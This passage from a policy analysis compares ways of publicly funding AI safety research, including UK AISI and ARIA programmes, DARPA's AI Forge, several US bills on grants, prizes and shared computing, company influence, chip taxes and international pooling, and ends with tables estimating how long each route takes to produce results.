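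Companies give this access voluntarily, and a company that disliked AISI's findings could offer less time or fewer tools for the next model. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a House bill, would leave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the same position. It would establish the Center in law for six years but give it no power to demand data from companies. The bill would also bar public bodies from using information that a company shared with the Center to regulate that company. This restriction might persuade companies to share more, but if the data revealed a serious danger, a regulator would need to establish it from other evidence.

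Pay is the other constraint. AISI has advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but far below what frontier companies offer. Paying 100 researchers £100,000 more each would cost £10 million a year, a sixth of AISI's planned £60 million budget. That may be cheaper than repeatedly losing senior people, such as the three who left to help found Resolution.

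Congress has considered the same problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one House bill would give the American Center $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let it pay "critical technical experts" more than the usual government limits. The bill is contentious because it would also override state AI laws. In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered a narrower bill for the Center and added interpretability research to its duties. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, withdrew an amendment that would have let the Center hire enough technical experts to do its work.

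Ministers can also change an institute's purpose quickly. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Voters can at least hold ministers responsible for such a decision, but a researcher planning a ten-year project has reason to worry that the institute's purpose will change again.

### Agencies run by programme managers

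ARIA gives each programme director a budget and wide freedom to choose projects. It originally set aside £18 million of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme for a single non-profit organisation. ARIA envisaged a secure facility that would keep a frontier AI system contained and use it to produce narrower tools with mathematical guarantees of safety. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

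ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before the deadline. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the teams. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. A colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple also cited shorter timelines as a reason for moving towards software and hardware, where researchers find out sooner whether an idea works.

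In 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, published a new plan in May focused on cyber security, and appointed Nora Ammann as director. It left its contracts for the underlying mathematical tools unchanged. That was sensible, because formal guarantees may take 5 to 15 years to develop and frequent changes of direction would harm that work most.

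ARIA moved money because it expected capable AI sooner, and few public funders have done so as openly. The cancelled award was 31 per cent of the programme's budget, and it took a few conversations to stop it. If Dalrymple was right, ARIA avoided paying for abilities that companies were about to develop anyway. The same reasoning could undermine the new plan, since Anthropic has already produced security proofs for 123 open-source libraries without a British grant.

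This freedom comes with little outside scrutiny. ARIA does not have to answer freedom of information requests, and ministers cannot dissolve it during its first ten years. These rules protect long-term research from politics, but they make a bad choice of director harder to correct.

DARPA runs a version of this model that involves more organisations. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA consulted eight frontier AI companies at a workshop in January 2026 (DARPA, 2026). In June 2026 it launched the programme with the NSF, setting 15 research challenges that will be revised every six months (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026).

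Under the rules in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle. Winners get 12 months to do the work and, in the first cycle, up to $1.5 million plus computing. One full award for each of the 15 challenges would therefore cost $22.5 million, excluding computing. Winners should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which would make most of the work a public good.

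A one-year award suits a team that already has its researchers, but it is too short for a doctorate, so it will do little to enlarge the field. The programme's military purpose also affects what it funds. Some of its challenges, such as secure test environments for AI agents, would help almost anyone who uses AI. Others aim to make AI dependable enough for armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt, which could make its use in dangerous settings both safer and more widespread.

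### Open grants

Open grants let researchers propose their own ideas, and expert reviewers choose among them. These grants suit alignment theory because a funder who doesn't know which approach will work can support several. But reviewers may reject an unusual idea that an ARIA director would fund, and researchers spend a lot of time on applications that fail. AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications.

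In December 2025 Representative Kevin Kiley proposed an American grant programme in *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (H.R. 6402). The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, would run it. The Academy has the advantage of being independent of companies and ministers, but the bill would not authorise a specific sum. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Academy would have to send Congress a detailed proposal and a budget. It would also have to consult the public on guiding principles for the grants.

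Congress could get research started sooner by giving the money to the NSF, which already has reviewers and grant officers. The Academy might be the better choice if Congress mainly wants protection from political interference, or if it doubts the NSF's judgement on AI safety.

The bill was still in committee on 1 September 2026, according to the legislation-tracking website PolicySoup. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

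### When prizes work

A prize works best when the funder can measure success but doesn't know who is likely to achieve it. DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge met both conditions. Teams built systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. A computer could check whether an attack succeeded and whether the repaired program still ran. CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the winning system, Mayhem, later received an $8 million defence contract. The prospect of such a contract gives teams another reason to enter.

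The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The Department of Homeland Security would have to start at least one competition in interpretability and one in robustness within 270 days of the bill becoming law.

Robustness is a good subject for a prize because attackers can try to break each entry, and the bill allows for this. A model that survives the competition might still fail against a new attack, so organisers would need to keep some attacks secret and invent others after the entries close.

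Interpretability is harder to score. Judges would consider whether an entry advances widely applicable principles, has practical value in risky uses and is likely to lead to standards. Experts could disagree about all of these, and a method can produce a convincing but wrong explanation of a model's behaviour. One solution would be to plant a hidden flaw in a model and reward the team that finds it, though success with planted flaws might not carry over to naturally occurring ones.

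The prize also has to be large enough to justify the cost of entering. If a single $5 million prize attracts ten equally good teams, each can expect to win $500,000 on average, so the prize alone does not justify an entry that costs $1 million to prepare. If all ten enter anyway, the government gets $10 million of research for $5 million. That is good value if the teams would otherwise have been idle, but much less so in a field short of experienced people, where nine teams may duplicate work and keep their methods secret from one another.

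DARPA reduced this problem in 2016 by giving each finalist $750,000 to prepare. The bill allows competitions in several phases, so Homeland Security could do something similar, but seven payments of that size would use more than half of the $10 million.

CSET argues that agencies could hold more competitions without much effect on their research budgets, and recommends AI safety and explainability as subjects. According to Senator Cory Booker's office (2026), a rival proposal would have the NSF offer prizes of at least $1 million. These prizes would cover AI problems in many fields, so only some of the money might go to safety.

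S. 3336 has one co-sponsor, and AIP, a physics organisation that tracks science bills, lists no action on it since its introduction in December 2025. Like the grant bill, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

### Shared computing

Academics need computing power to experiment on large models, and they become less independent if they get it from the companies whose models they study. A public computing service can remove that dependence, but such services are not always free of company support. The American pilot, the National AI Research Resource, opened with help from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

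Two recent American efforts would expand shared computing. The NSF announced state and regional AI infrastructure hubs for researchers, students and educators. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent by law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the act among the bills included in a wider package. The act could become law as part of that package, or be delayed if Congress can't agree on the rest.

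The American Leadership in AI Act also covers shared computing, along with prizes, deepfakes, tax credits and much else. Ted Lieu and Obernolte introduced it in April 2026, and the House sent it to seven committees, according to Bill Sponsor. LegiScan shows that it was still in committee in early September. The narrower bills moved much faster, and House Science Committee Democrats list ten that their committee approved in June.

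Shared computing is a weak way to fund AI safety unless its managers reserve computing time for safety research. Otherwise, the time can go to work that doesn't make AI safer, such as a biologist's study of proteins. The machines also don't give anyone access to the weights of a closed model. They are most useful for research on open-weight models and for checking results that companies have published.

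### Joint funds and company influence

Joint funds add private money, computing and expertise to a public budget. ARIA, Google DeepMind and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences have backed a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety, which studies what happens when many AI systems interact. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up 21 per cent of the first round of AISI's Alignment Project.

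AISI also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's money goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay the testers' salaries, but AISI would have a smaller grant programme if OpenAI withdrew. A company can also influence a field without asking for a favourable result, by funding the questions it finds useful, because researchers who need money will tend to work on them.

The AI Biosecurity Lab depends much more heavily on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits and other support, twice the government's contribution. The conflict of interest is smaller than it would be at AISI, because the lab is meant to defend against disease, not judge AI models. But once its scientists have built their methods around the two companies' models, changing suppliers could be slow and expensive. The government might then hesitate to restrict either company, even if neither made a threat.

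AI Forge has similar links. Its programme manager, Marge (2026), shows the frontier companies as the programme's scientific advisory board and lists model credits as part of its support. It also has some safeguards. DARPA and the NSF lead the council that makes the final selection, and open licences make it harder for one company to keep the results to itself. The American Leadership in AI Act would also protect the Center by letting staff and outsiders anonymously report breaches of scientific integrity.

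Those rules would not stop a company from withdrawing access after an embarrassing test. A stronger safeguard would be a contract that guarantees access for several years whatever the findings. It would also let the public body publish without the company's approval, except where details would help an attacker. Governments should also pay for the credits their evaluators use. Staff who test a company's models could be required to wait a year before taking a job there, though such a rule would make recruitment harder unless pay rose.

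### Who should pay

Comparisons with other budgets suggest spending $1 billion to $3 billion a year, or $3 to $9 per American. General taxation could easily cover that, so the case for a special tax depends on fairness and incentives, because AI companies create much of the risk and would bear only part of the damage.

Jones has raised the idea of a tax on AI chips. If, for illustration, half of the $650 billion that four large companies planned to invest in 2026 went to such chips, a 1 per cent tax would raise $3.25 billion. A tax that low would hardly slow AI development, and one high enough to do so would raise far more than safety researchers could use.

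A chip tax is fairly easy to collect because few companies make the most advanced chips. But buyers could move their data centres abroad, and the tax would also fall on hospitals and universities unless the law exempted them. Revenue would rise and fall with investment in AI, which would make it harder for an institute to pay permanent staff. An institute funded by the tax would also gain financially from the growth in AI it was supposed to examine.

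A charge on developers could be more precise. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of their products since 1992, and these now provide nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget. The agency negotiates the terms with the industry before Congress renews them every five years, and critics worry that this brings it too close to the companies it regulates. Fees for AI testing would carry the same risk, so the legislature should set them and developers should not choose who tests their systems.

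Charging developers suits evaluation best, because the government can identify whose model it is testing and what the test costs. Alignment theory benefits everyone, including people who will use systems that no company has built yet, so general taxation or a broad chip tax is a better way to fund it.

### Pooling money between countries

An international fund could reduce free riding by fixing each country's share in advance. Members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. If all countries split a $1 billion AI safety fund in the same way, the United States would pay about $250 million a year and Britain about $30 million. Britain already plans to spend more than twice that amount on AISI alone, but the American share would be 25 times the Center's 2026 appropriation, so the main financial obstacle would be securing the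 US government's contribution.

Governments also like to fund their own countries' researchers. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead AI Forge projects, whereas the Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries. Political disputes can interrupt even established schemes. Britain stayed outside the EU's Horizon research programme until 2024, partly because of a quarrel over trade rules in Northern Ireland.

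Secrecy is harder to overcome. Sharing a test of whether a model can design a pathogen could teach a hostile government how to design one, so rival states are unlikely to exchange such tests. Alignment theory is easier to share, as are methods for verifying an international agreement. Both sides would have to trust those methods, so they might want to develop them together.

A new treaty body is probably too slow for anyone who expects severe harm soon. Governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started four years later. ITER, the international fusion project, began with an agreement in 2006 and now expects to start research in 2034. A grant fund could move faster because it doesn't need to build a large machine, especially if several governments paid into a programme that one of them already ran.

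### From decision to first result

The next table estimates how long each route takes. The estimates for the two bills start when they become law, and the others start from the public decisions described here.

| Route | Research or competition starts | First results | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at an existing institute | Within weeks | Weeks to months | AISI's work with models before release |
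| New institute | Within a year | 13 months | Britain's taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, from April 2023 to its first test results in May 2024 |
| Grants from an existing institute | 7 months | About 2.5 years | The Alignment Project, then two years of research |
| New DARPA programme | About 1.5 years | About 2.5 years | AI Forge, if its first awards start in January 2027 |
| Prizes under a new law | 9 months | About 3.5 years | S. 3336, if a contest lasts as long as the Cyber Grand Challenge |
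| Grants under a new law | About 2.5 years | About 4.5 years | H.R. 6402, with a year for the proposal, a year for the budget and seven months to choose projects |
| Shared computing | 6 months to 2 years | Depends on the project | The American pilot's first awards, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer |

AI Forge shows that much of the delay can come before the research starts. The White House published its plan in July 2025, and Granted AI lists the first deadline for proposals as 24 August 2026. In late August, 129 institutions had joined, but no project had begun. Later rounds should be quicker because the rules and advisory boards now exist.

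The table uses the invented early and late harm timelines to show how such delays reduce a project's benefit. It compares starting a project after seven months, as the Alignment Project did, with starting it after two years and seven months, as might happen under a new grant law. As before, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the project needs two years of research and then removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

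| | Start after 7 months | Start after 2 years 7 months | Cost of the slower route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 0.72 points | 0.46 points | $2.7 billion |
| Late curve | 0.96 points | 0.91 points | $0.5 billion |

The slower institution might still be the better choice if its reviewers pick better projects. To make up for the delay, those projects would have to be about 6 per cent more effective on the late curve and nearly 60 per cent more effective on the early curve.
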